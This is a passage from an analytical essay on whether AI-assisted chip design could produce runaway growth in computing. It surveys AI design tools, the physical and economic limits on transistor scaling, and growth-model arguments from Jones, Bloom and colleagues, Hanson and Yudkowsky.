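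In Kurzweil's formula, the resources devoted to computation depend only on time, whereas in Moravec's V = W² the number of computers grows because knowledge (W) does. Yet Kurzweil's explanation, as Sandberg summarises it, is that people devote more resources to computation as it becomes more cost-effective. If so, his formula omits this feedback. Even if resources grew only as W^0.1, the rate of discovery would be proportional to W^1.1, which is enough for a singularity.

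Capital can complete the feedback loop in the same way, as in Aghion and colleagues' Type II example. In a similar model that Sandberg describes, research output depends on existing knowledge raised to a power θ and on capital raised to a power β. With a constant population, this model can still produce a singularity if θ + β is above 1, although neither knowledge nor capital need be enough alone. Whether computers can accelerate their own improvement therefore depends partly on whether better computers attract more investment, as well as on what engineers do with them.

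### What computers now contribute to chip design

None of these models measures how much faster a better computer makes chip design. Recent results give some numbers for particular steps, but nearly all come from companies describing their own products.

Faster chips help most directly with simulation. NVIDIA's *Silicon Express Lanes* describes GATSPI, a tool that runs detailed logic simulations on graphics processors (GPUs). It finishes in seconds a job that takes a full day on an ordinary processor, a speedup of more than a thousandfold. Part of that speedup comes from rewriting the software for a different kind of chip, so the next GPU will not repeat that part.

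When a factory introduces a new manufacturing process, chip designers have to redraw their standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that they combine into larger ones. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, described this work in a 2026 conversation with Google's Jeff Dean. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, redrawing 2,500 to 3,000 cells used to take eight engineers about ten months. A program called NVCell, which learns by trial and error, now does it overnight on one GPU. Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* quotes Dally as saying its results are better than human designs.

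Designers also have to decide where each block of a circuit goes. Google's AlphaChip learns to do this by training on earlier chips. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the company has used AlphaChip's layouts in every generation of the TPU, Google's AI chip, since 2020. Researchers dispute how much better these layouts are than the alternatives. A team at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that older search techniques and commercial software often did better. Google's researchers replied that the team hadn't trained it on earlier chips first and had used far less computing power. This is a serious objection, since AlphaChip depends on that training. But most designers don't have Google's earlier TPUs to train it on, so its success inside Google may not carry over to them.

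Google's AlphaEvolve is used to improve both circuits and software. It uses language models to propose programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system removed unnecessary bits from an already highly optimised arithmetic circuit, which engineers then put into a forthcoming TPU. In software, better scheduling recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. A 23% speedup of one important routine cut the training time of Gemini models by 1%, which implies that the routine took up only about a twentieth of that time.

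These savings are small, since Moore's law delivers a 1% improvement in about ten days. It matters more for the loop that AlphaEvolve cut the work of optimising such routines from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the system a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. It also reported that the system had taken two days to find better rules for what a computer keeps in its fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months.

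Other companies also report better circuits. According to Tom's Hardware, Dally said that one of Nvidia's trial-and-error systems produces circuit designs 20% or 30% better than human ones. In November 2026, OpenAI described how its models had improved the circuits of its first chip, Jalapeño, which runs trained AI models. *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives OpenAI's estimate that changes the models proposed shrank the circuitry of the chip's vector units by about 13% and that of its matrix units by about 10%. One redesigned multiplier took up 15% less area and needed one clock cycle instead of two. Engineers confirmed the improvements on the finished silicon.

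Making each unit 13% smaller leaves room for 15% more units, which is about five months of progress under Moore's law, but these units are only part of the chip. Working with the chipmaker AMD, OpenAI also used its models to improve important blocks of a flagship GPU by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. AMD has already used some of the changes in designs it sent for manufacture. 凤凰网 reports that, according to OpenAI, the collaboration achieved about a year's normal design progress in less than five months. If so, this part of the work went at least 2.4 times as fast as usual, though the estimate depends on what AMD's engineers would have managed without the models.

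The time AI saved on a whole chip is harder to estimate. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that Jalapeño had gone from design to production in nine months, with help from OpenAI's models. Jon Peddie Research, a firm that follows the graphics industry, estimates that reaching tape-out alone took roughly 16 months. Tape-out comes before production, so the two figures must have different starting points. SemiAnalysis, which analyzes chips, accepts that AI sped up the design but also credits heavy spending, pragmatic choices and an unusually strong team, and nobody built the same chip without AI for comparison.

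### From specification to layout

An agent that carries a design from start to finish could save more time than a tool that improves one step. The big suppliers of design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, now all sell AI agents. Downing (2026) points out in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that these agents still rely on the older tools underneath.

The start-up Verkor has gone furthest towards automating the whole design of a chip. Krishna and colleagues gave its agent, Design Conductor, 219 words of requirements for a simple processor. Within twelve hours the agent produced a complete layout, which in simulation performed about as well as a budget Intel processor from 2011. It also made mistakes that no experienced designer would make. It once reasoned that fewer lines of code would shorten the slowest path through the circuit. The team concluded that experienced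 architects still have to guide the agent.

Five months after that test, a new version of the agent, built on newer language models, could handle tasks 80 times as large. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) had it design an accelerator for language models, which took 80 hours. The result was a layout for an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, so the test did not involve making a new chip. The agent had too few servers to check the design against a complete language model on anything but very short inputs, so more computing power would have directly improved the work.

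Checking takes up much of the time and money in ordinary chip design too. Krishna and colleagues cite estimates that verification, the search for design errors, accounts for more than half of total spending. If an error isn't found before manufacture, the factory may have to make new masks, and a set for the most advanced process costs more than $30 million. Dally called verification the "really long pole", meaning the step that most limits how fast a design can be finished. According to Tom's Hardware, he also said Nvidia was still a long way from having AI design a chip without human input.

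Verkor's team is more optimistic and expects agents to cut the time to tape-out for the most complex designs from 18–36 months to 3–6 months. That forecast is for future teams of human experts and agents, and the company has a commercial interest in it. It also excludes manufacturing, which comes after tape-out. In the manufacturing example in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a company called Substrate used the system to run its chip-printing simulations several times faster. Faster simulations may lead to a better printing process, but they don't shorten a wafer's time in the factory.

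A singularity would also require faster computers to keep saving substantial time in chip development. NVCell has already cut ten months of work to one night. A computer twice as fast would save only another half a night, and the chip would still have to be verified and manufactured.

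## Why does chip improvement get harder as components shrink?

A chip is made of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, joined by layers of metal wire. Until the mid-2000s, making transistors smaller also made them faster and cut the power each one used. Manufacturers can still shrink them, but this no longer automatically improves speed or power use, and each reduction in size costs more than the last.

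### Dennard scaling and its end

In the usual kind of transistor, current flows along a channel between two electrodes, the source and the drain. A third electrode, the gate, lies above the channel with a thin insulator in between. The current turns on when the gate's voltage passes a threshold.

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) showed how to shrink this transistor without changing how it behaves. They divided its voltages and all its dimensions, including the thickness of the insulator, by the same factor κ, and multiplied the concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon by κ. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, then stays the same, so electrons travel at the same speed over a shorter distance and the transistor switches κ times as fast. Its power use and area both fall by a factor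 of κ², so each square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before.

The IBM team tested this with κ = 5, thinning the insulator from 100 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) to 20 nm. When they rescaled the axes by five, the small transistor's electrical curves nearly matched the large one's.

According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), κ was typically 1.4 per generation. The table shows what one such step does, and what happens if the voltage stays fixed while the clock still speeds up.

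| Multiplied by, per generation | Dennard scaling | Voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 |

The energy needed to switch a component is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it takes up per volt) times the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage alone cuts the energy to a quarter.

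Manufacturers followed the rule only loosely. Voltages stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s because the industry had just moved to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws power mainly when it switches, and this saved enough power without a voltage cut. Voltages then fell in step with transistor size until the 130 nm generation, which ran at about 1.3 volts. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) reported that voltages had barely fallen since. They are now about 0.7 volts.

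Voltage stopped falling because thermal motion gives a few electrons enough energy to cross the channel even when the transistor is off. The number of these electrons depends exponentially on the threshold voltage. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, lowering the threshold by 0.06 volts multiplies this leakage by ten. If the threshold is 0.3 volts, one Dennard step lowers it to 0.21 volts, and each transistor leaks about 27 times as much. Dennard's team had seen this in 1974 and wrote that designers would have to accept it, since the effect depends on temperature and not on size. The leakage hardly mattered then because thresholds were high.

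Because the threshold voltage had stopped falling, the supply voltage had to stay well above it or the transistors would have switched slowly. Chips then moved towards the right-hand column of the table. Designers had made matters worse by roughly doubling clock speeds each generation instead of raising them 1.4-fold, and power per unit of area had already risen thirtyfold. The National Research Council put the limit for air cooling at about 130 watts per chip. Clock speeds, which had climbed from 5 million cycles a second in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000, levelled off at a few billion. Even at a fixed clock speed, each generation gives off 1.4 times as much heat as the last if all the transistors stay busy.

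### Leakage, variation and wiring

Electrons can also pass through a barrier that is thin enough, a quantum effect called tunnelling. This leakage current rises exponentially as the barrier gets thinner, so the gate's insulator couldn't keep shrinking. According to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026), the insulator leaks once it is less than about seven atoms thick. A redesign in 2007 replaced the traditional silicon dioxide with hafnium oxide, which gives the gate the same control over the channel at a greater thickness.

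To reduce leakage between source and drain, manufacturers in the 2010s stood the channel up as a fin, so that the gate could cover three of its sides. In the newest transistors, called nanosheets, the gate surrounds the channel completely. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that if Nvidia's H100, an AI chip with 80 billion transistors, had used the older flat transistors, leakage alone could have consumed 520 watts. With the leakage that researchers have measured in fins, the estimate is about a hundredth of a watt.

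A working chip leaks more than that, because designers accept more leakage to reduce total power. Lowering the transistors' threshold voltage increases leakage but lets the whole chip run at a lower voltage. Horowitz and colleagues cite a result by Nose and Sakurai that a chip uses the least total power when leakage is about 30% of switching power. Leakage is therefore partly a design choice, and forecasts of it can be wrong. In the early 2000s, the industry's roadmap predicted that leakage would soon account for most of a processor's power, but this never happened.

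Variation between transistors is harder to eliminate through design. When IBM's original transistor was shrunk to a 1,000 nm channel, a cube of silicon as wide as the channel contained about 25,000 impurity atoms. Under Dennard's rules, a cube as wide as a 50 nm channel would contain about 60. Because the atoms land at random, the count varies between transistors by less than 1% at 1,000 nm and by about 13% at 50 nm. Newer designs put few impurities in the channel, but they are so small that a rough edge or one extra layer of atoms makes a noticeable difference.

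Horowitz and colleagues explain why variation between transistors increases energy use. A manufacturer has to promise a speed that the slow transistors can reach and a power limit that the leaky ones don't exceed. If threshold voltages vary with a standard deviation of 0.03 volts, average leakage in ideal transistors is nearly double that of a transistor with the average threshold, because the leakiest contribute so much. The manufacturer can raise the voltage a little when a whole chip is slow, but can't adjust it separately for each of billions of transistors.

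Wires have never scaled well. If a wire shrinks by a factor of κ in all three dimensions, its resistance rises by the same factor. Dennard's team found that signals take just as long to travel along it, even though the transistors at each end are faster. If the wire still has to cross the whole chip, its resistance rises by a factor of κ² while its capacitance stays the same, so with κ = 1.4 the delay doubles every generation unless engineers thicken the wire or insert amplifiers. Electrons in very thin wires also collide with the surfaces, which raises the resistance further.

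Ho and colleagues found that capacitance per centimetre of wire stayed the same from 2007 to 2022. Sending one bit across a chip now takes about four times as much energy as a 16-bit arithmetic operation. But Lammers reports in Semiconductor Digest that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC cut resistance and capacitance by up to 20% in the lowest layer of connections in its 2 nm process. In some upcoming processes, TSMC is also moving the power supply to the back of the chip, which frees space for signal wires on the front.

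### Memory cells that barely shrink

Processors keep the data they use most in SRAM, a fast memory on the same chip that usually stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. The cell has to hold its value when the processor reads it, but change when the processor writes a new one. That requires a careful balance between the six transistors, and random variation upsets it. TSMC's latest SRAM packs about 38 million bits into a square millimetre, so even if only one cell in a million failed, every square millimetre would contain about 38 faulty bits.

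WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the SRAM (on-chip memory) cell in the main version of TSMC's 3 nm process was the same size as in the 5 nm process before it, at 0.021 square micrometres. Logic (the circuits that calculate) had meanwhile shrunk about as usual. TSMC's *Memory* gives the same cell size for the 2 nm process. Its SRAM is still 10% denser than the previous generation's because engineers shrank the circuits around the cells, as Lapedus explains in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*. SRAM density rose by 19% over the roughly five years from the 5 nm process to the 2 nm one, whereas at the pace of Moore's law it would have grown nearly sixfold.

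Intel has reached the same cell size. The Tom's Hardware article *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A* lists Intel's cell at 0.021 square micrometres, down from 0.024 in an earlier process.

WikiChip Fuse calculated the size of a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. The chip would measure 56 square millimetres in the 5 nm process and 44 in the 3 nm process. The SRAM would take up 12.6 square millimetres in both, so its share would rise from 22.5% to nearly 30%. Even if the logic shrank to nothing, the SRAM would keep the chip at 22.5% of its 5 nm size. Designers can move some memory to a separate chip, but this makes the connections longer.

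### Printing finer patterns

Factories print a chip's pattern with light. The finest detail they can print is proportional to the light's wavelength divided by the lens system's numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light it gathers. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Their only supplier, the Dutch company ASML, has raised the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 in its newest "High-NA" machines. According to ASML figures reported by the chip-industry site AnySilicon, these machines have a resolution of about 8 nm, print features 1.7 times smaller, and fit up to 2.9 times as many transistors per unit of area, or about one and a half doublings.

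Each of ASML's newer chip-printing machines costs up to $400 million, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). It also prints only half the area that an older machine prints at a time, so a factory may have to stitch a large chip together from two exposures. *最贵光刻机，不好卖了？*, from the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻, says that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, set capability, maturity and reasonable cost as conditions for adoption. The older machines can also print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra step takes time and adds defects.

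Intel was the first to adopt the new machine. *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the company was using it for a few layers of some laptop processors, with about as many working chips per wafer as the multi-step method gives. *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (Huang, 2026) counted ten machines running at four customers that September and argued that their adoption now depends more on cost than on optics. TSMC plans to use them in volume production from 2030. The industry has also agreed to develop larger masks, which Ars Technica says could raise the machines' output by 40%.

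### What "2 nm" means, and what it delivers

Process names such as "2 nm" once matched the size of a real feature, but manufacturers kept reducing the number by about 30% per generation after the features stopped shrinking that fast. No important feature on a 2 nm chip now measures 2 nm. In a 3 nm process, neighbouring gates are 48 nm apart, according to Ho and colleagues.

Transistor density is a better guide to component size than a label such as "2 nm". All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* cites estimates by the analysis firm TechInsights of 313 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's 2 nm process, N2. Intel's 18A has about 238 million and Samsung's 2 nm process 231 million, so TSMC's process is about a third denser than two others with nearly the same label. At TSMC's density, the average area per transistor is a square about 57 nm wide.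 If each transistor occupied a square 2 nm wide, about 800 times as many would fit. These densities are for logic circuits, and a real chip has a lower overall density because it also contains memory and other circuits.

TSMC publishes its own figures for how much each process improves on an earlier one. A14 and A13 are its next main processes, and N2U is a refinement of its 2 nm process.

| Process | Compared with | Faster at the same power | Or less power at the same speed | Density | Production |
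|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 3 nm | 15% | 30% | over 1.15 times | 2025 |
| N2U | N2P, an improved N2 | 3–4% | 8–10% | 1.02–1.03 times | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | up to 15% | up to 30% | over 1.2 times | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | no figure | no figure | 6% less area | 2029 |

The N2 figures come from TSMC's technical summary of the process, and the A14 figures come from TSMC's account of its 2025 symposium. TSMC (2026) announced the other two in April.

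Each generation of Dennard scaling delivered twice the transistors, 1.4 times the speed and half the power per transistor at once. A customer moving from N2 to A14 gets about 20% more transistors in the same area, and must choose between a modest gain in speed and a larger gain in power, a cut of 30%. Since the two processes are about three years apart, logic density is rising by roughly 6% a year, and would take about eleven years to double. Power efficiency is improving faster, doubling about every six years for customers who choose the power cut.

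These rates cover only the manufacturing process. Chips can improve faster than this if designers use the transistors better or make the chips larger.

### The cost of a factory

Moore's second law, also called Rock's law after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a leading-edge chip factory doubles about every four years. In April 2024, TSMC expected to spend more than $65 billion on three factories in Arizona, or about $22 billion each. In March 2025, it raised the planned total to $165 billion for six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre.

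A more expensive factory can still make cheaper transistors if density rises faster than the factory's cost. When density doubled every two years and the cost of a factory doubled every four, the factory cost per transistor halved every four years. At 6% a year, density rises by only about a quarter in four years. If factory costs still doubled in that time and each factory's output of wafers stayed the same, the factory cost per transistor would rise by more than half. Manufacturers can process more wafers in each factory, but they also have to pay for the growing research effort behind each generation.

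### How far physics would allow

Most of these obstacles are engineering difficulties, and the physical limits are still some way off. Silicon's crystal pattern repeats every half a nanometre, and Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the shortest workable gate is between 0.5 and 3 nm long. Since a transistor is usually about five times as wide as its gate is long, the smallest would be 2.5 to 15 nm wide. If gates could be spaced that closely, instead of 48 nm apart, and everything else shrank in proportion, a single layer could hold between 10 and 370 times as many transistors, or three to eight and a half doublings. Yet the industry's 2022 roadmap projected that the spacing would fall only to 38 nm by 2037, which would allow 1.6 times as many.

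Landauer's principle sets a separate limit on energy use. An operation that destroys information must give off at least kT·log 2 of heat for each bit lost, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Ordinary logic gates destroy information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so the inputs can't always be recovered from the output. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. According to Ho and colleagues, switching a CMOS gate takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules, or about 35,000 times as much.

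Chips can't use all of that room. Near the Landauer limit, thermal noise would keep flipping bits, and reliable storage takes ten to a hundred times as much energy. Most of a chip's energy also goes into charging wires. Ho and colleagues therefore add up two costs for each arithmetic operation:

energy = Q·N + C·L·N·V²

Q is the energy per switch, and N is the number of transistors that switch, each of which charges a wire. C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average wire length, and V is the voltage. The calculation used many combinations of values sampled from a plausible range for each quantity, such as 30 to 3,000 switches for the simplest useful operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts. The central result is an efficiency about 207 times that of the H100, or 7.7 doublings. One standard deviation either way gives a range of 5.4 to 10 doublings.

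The efficiency of graphics chips has recently doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, 7.7 doublings take 21 years, so counting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the limit in the early 2040s. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimated that the trend would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years, assuming efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years, as it had from 1946 to 2009. In its most pessimistic case, where every transistor discards a bit on every cycle, the gap closes in less than 18 years. With a doubling time of 2.7 years, closing the same gap would take about 31 years.

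I put more weight on the estimate by Ho and colleagues because it includes the wires, although some of its ranges span a factor of a hundred.

 

The energy efficiency of CMOS chips has a limit, so it cannot sustain singular growth, which would need infinitely many doublings. The limit does not rule out a few doublings that come faster and faster before it is reached, but the rising cost and shrinking gains of recent chip generations are evidence against them.

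The cost of energy also limits how cheap computing can get. In 2023, an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If hardware became a hundred times cheaper while its energy efficiency stayed the same, electricity would make up most of the total cost.

### Can other methods take over?

Computing may keep improving after one method reaches its limit. Kurzweil argued that it has moved through five paradigms, with a new one taking over when the last could improve no further: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

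The history is accurate but incomplete. The National Research Council describes the same changes, from relays onwards, and notes that each one made computation faster and reduced its cost and energy use. The move to CMOS in the 1980s was a smaller change of the same kind, which cut the power needed for a computation more than thirtyfold. But engineers had invented CMOS in 1963, two decades before the industry needed it.

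No such replacement was ready when Dennard scaling ended. The National Research Council warned in 2011 that many candidates also control electrons across a thermal barrier, and so would face power limits of their own. Fifteen years later, TSMC's roadmap to 2029 still consists of silicon transistors. In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, Markov (2014) describes how engineers got around several earlier limits, but adds that the difficulties of new technologies may be signs of limits nobody has identified yet.

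Engineers instead used the same transistors differently. They put several slower processors on each chip, which helps only when a task divides into parts that can run at the same time. They also built specialised chips, in which many arithmetic units share one set of control circuits. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 still uses about ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier needs, so removing all the overhead would yield a little over three more doublings. Shorter numbers also save energy, because the energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts that energy by a factor of about 16, but leaves only two more halvings before a number is a single bit.

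Chip packages have grown faster than Moore's law. TSMC measures its packages in reticles, where one reticle is the largest area that a standard machine can print at once. It now makes packages of 5.5 reticles and plans packages of 14 for 2028, enough for about ten large processors and twenty stacks of memory. At that rate, package area doubles about every 18 months. For 2029, TSMC plans a system of 40 reticles on a single wafer. A standard wafer has an area of about 80 reticles, so the system could double in size at most once more.

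A larger package contains more silicon, but it doesn't make each transistor cheaper or more efficient. Ten processors that each draw 700 watts, like the H100, need 7 kilowatts and a way to remove the heat. Stacking processors makes cooling harder, since two layers give off twice the heat through the same area. TSMC plans to stack A14 chips in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections between layers per unit of area as its 2 nm stacks have. Its optical links, due to enter production in 2026, use half as much energy to move data as pluggable modules on the circuit board, but they don't reduce the energy used for calculation.

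Reversible computing would go further, because Landauer's minimum doesn't apply to a circuit that keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* calls this the only way around the minimum. The circuit also has to recover the energy stored in its wires and transistors instead of turning it into heat. Ho and colleagues left such designs out of their estimate because they would require substantial hardware redesign, partly to keep signals arriving at the right time.

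## Which is stronger in chipmaking, better tools or harder problems?

Better tools and harder problems both matter more as chips improve, so the outcome depends on which effect grows faster. An equation the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 can represent both effects.

### Both effects in one equation

Jones wrote the growth of a technology as

dx/dt = δ·L^λ·x^(1−β).

Here x is the level of the technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The research-input exponent λ measures how much research output rises with labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done. If it is 0.5, they get only 41% more done, because they duplicate one another's work. The difficulty exponent β measures how quickly the problems get harder. If β is 0.2, the same percentage improvement takes about 15% more research each time x doubles.

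Dividing by x gives the fractional rate, g = δ·L^λ·x^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, g falls as the technology advances.

The picture changes if computers do the research. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and suppose a fixed budget pays for machines that work as researchers. Research labour is then proportional to x, so L = C·x for some constant C. Ord makes the same substitution for AI software. The result is

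g = k·x^(λ−β), where k = δ·C^λ.

If λ exceeds β, every improvement raises g, and x becomes infinite at a finite date. If the two are equal, g stays constant. If β is larger, g falls. The table shows all three cases, each starting at the Moore's law rate of 0.347 a year.

| λ − β | g after 10 years | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 1.13 | 368-fold | infinite (singularity after 14 years) |
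| 0 | 0.347 | 32-fold | 1,024-fold |
| −0.2 | 0.205 | 14-fold | 77-fold |

In real chipmaking, people still do much of the research and computers help them. To cover this, let a be the percentage by which effective research labour rises when computers improve by 1%. If a is 0, better computers make no difference to research, and if a is 1, research labour rises in step with computing power. With H as the human effort, the equation becomes

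g = k·H^λ·x^(aλ−β).

The net exponent is now aλ − β, the strength of the tools minus the difficulty of the problems.

### How a constant rate can hide a race

Under Moore's law, g stayed roughly constant for decades. This could mean that the net exponent was zero, with better tools exactly offsetting harder problems, or that it was negative and companies kept g up by hiring more researchers.

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues checked this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017) by measuring research effort. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or nearly 7% a year, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at about 35%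 a year. The same percentage improvement therefore took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Their 2020 article puts the increase at more than 18-fold.

For g to stay constant, growth in effort must exactly offset the negative exponent. If λ is 1, the net exponent is −7% divided by 35%, or −0.2. Bloom and colleagues call the 0.2 "β", and it reflects the effect of harder problems minus the effect of better tools. Tools are included because their measure of research effort counts a computer at its price, however fast it is, so any research that faster computers made possible appears as higher productivity per researcher.

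On this evidence, harder problems have slowed progress in chipmaking more than better tools have sped it up, and a growing research effort has made up the difference. With effort held at its 1971 level, the equation gives about a thousandfold increase in transistors by 2014, instead of about three-millionfold, and the doubling time lengthens from two years to eight.

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the American economy as a whole, yet chips have one of the lowest difficulty exponents that Bloom and colleagues found. They put the exponent at 3.4 for the whole economy and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. Chip research became less productive so quickly because chips improved so quickly, which took a huge expansion of research. Bloom and colleagues think companies kept funding that research because demand for better chips was growing so fast.

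Chip companies may also have kept g constant partly by choice. They treated Moore's law as a target, and Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research budget to meet it. If so, the problems could have become much harder in some years and hardly changed in others, even though the curve is smooth. Yudkowsky thinks the people who set those budgets could confirm or rule this out.

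### Is the 18-fold figure right?

The answer depends on which research is counted. Bloom and colleagues' narrowest measure weights each company's research spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. At Intel, this share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. By this measure, research effort rose eightfold, which makes the net exponent about −0.14. A broad measure gives a 26-fold rise and an exponent of −0.22. Counting Intel alone gives a nearly 350-fold rise, but this mostly reflects the company's own growth, since it had only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

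Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object to defining an idea as something that raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold over the same period. Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit and that they were asking whether exponential growth is getting harder. That reply is enough here because a singularity depends on the percentage rate.

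The other objection is that the 18-fold increase could disappear under different assumptions. Guzey and colleagues start from the eightfold measure and halve it, assuming that semiconductor research now serves twice as many uses besides processors. They divide the result by four in case the best researchers have left for software, then halve it again in case ageing companies have become less efficient. Each doubling would then take half as much research effort as in 1971.

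The first of these steps, from 18 to 8, rests on patent data, but the other three are guesses. Guzey and colleagues offer the guesses to show how fragile the estimate is, and say it is extremely unlikely that the effort needed stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues had tried to allow for talent by dividing spending by wages, since weaker researchers should earn less. Guzey and colleagues answer that nobody has shown pay tracks talent closely enough. The size of the exponent is therefore uncertain, but only several large errors in the same direction would change its sign.

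Later evidence makes the problems look harder still. From 1995 to 2015, spending by TSMC and the equipment makers, again divided by wages, rose about eightfold, though some of that rise may reflect TSMC's growth from a small company. If transistor counts grew at 35% a year throughout, the net exponent was about −0.3. Since then, growth in the density of TSMC's newest logic processes has slowed to about 6% a year. Bloom and colleagues had assumed no slowdown, and noted that one would strengthen their result.

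### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In a 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, the economist Robin Hanson argued that improvements get harder because people tend to make the easiest ones first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and factory workers' productivity rises more slowly as they gain experience. People who expect an explosion, he argued, imagine an engineer that keeps redesigning itself to be 1% smarter, and they assume that this task stays equally hard. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design tasks had become harder.

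Yudkowsky replies that engineers had better computers but still thought at the same speed, so improvements in chips fed back only weakly into chip design. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he compares weak feedback to an investor who reinvests only 0.1% of his earnings. The feedback exists, but its effects take a very long time to show. In a thought experiment about Intel, he guessed that using computers ten years older would lengthen the doubling time from 18 months to about 19, and that using computers from ten years ahead would shorten it to about 17.

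At the 18-month rate he used, computers become about a hundred times faster in ten years. His guess that this would speed up research by only 6% implies that a is about 0.01. If the engineers were programs running on their own chips, a would be 1, and six doublings in chip speed would make their research 64 times faster.

Hanson answered in the comments that each factor in a loop can encourage the next without growth accelerating. He also thought the model left out things that even the simplest growth models include. His first point is right, because in the equation feedback accelerates growth only if aλ exceeds β.

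Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why Moore's law should continue on schedule after machines became far more intelligent than people. Kurzweil suggested that the problems might get harder at the same rate as the machines got better at solving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. A mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he found it absurd that it should still need 18 months to develop the next chip. He also argued that with any regular rise in difficulty steep enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could never have kept up Moore's law, yet they did.

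This last argument is strong if tools contributed little. If *a* is near zero, β could be as large as λ only if research effort had grown as fast as the number of transistors. The number of transistors rose more than a millionfold, while effort rose 18-fold. Yudkowsky quotes Carl Shulman's similar observation that Intel does not employ 343 million people.

But the argument fails if tools contributed a lot. With λ at 1, the measurements by Bloom and colleagues imply that β equals 0.2 + a. The more computers have already helped, the harder the problems must have become to cancel that help, and the less we would gain by replacing the engineers with machines. The table assumes that machines take over all the research at the Moore's law rate, with no physical limits.

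| Past help from computers (a) | Difficulty (β) | Net exponent with human engineers | Net exponent with machines only | Result with machines only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.21 | −0.2 | +0.79 | singularity after 3.7 years |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 | +0.3 | singularity after 9.6 years |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | g falls |

All three rows fit the historical record equally well. As long as a was below about 0.8, Hanson can be right that difficulty kept pace with better tools, and Yudkowsky can also be right that closing the loop would have a dramatic effect. Settling the question would take a measurement of how much computers speed up chip research, not a longer record of Moore's law.

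### How much have computers helped?

Researchers could test this directly by giving similar design teams different amounts of computing power and recording when each finished. No such experiment seems to exist, but there is indirect evidence.

In a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a reader objected that engineers could not simulate a modern chip on computers from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines, and he expected this to cost an insignificant part of its income. He conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem.

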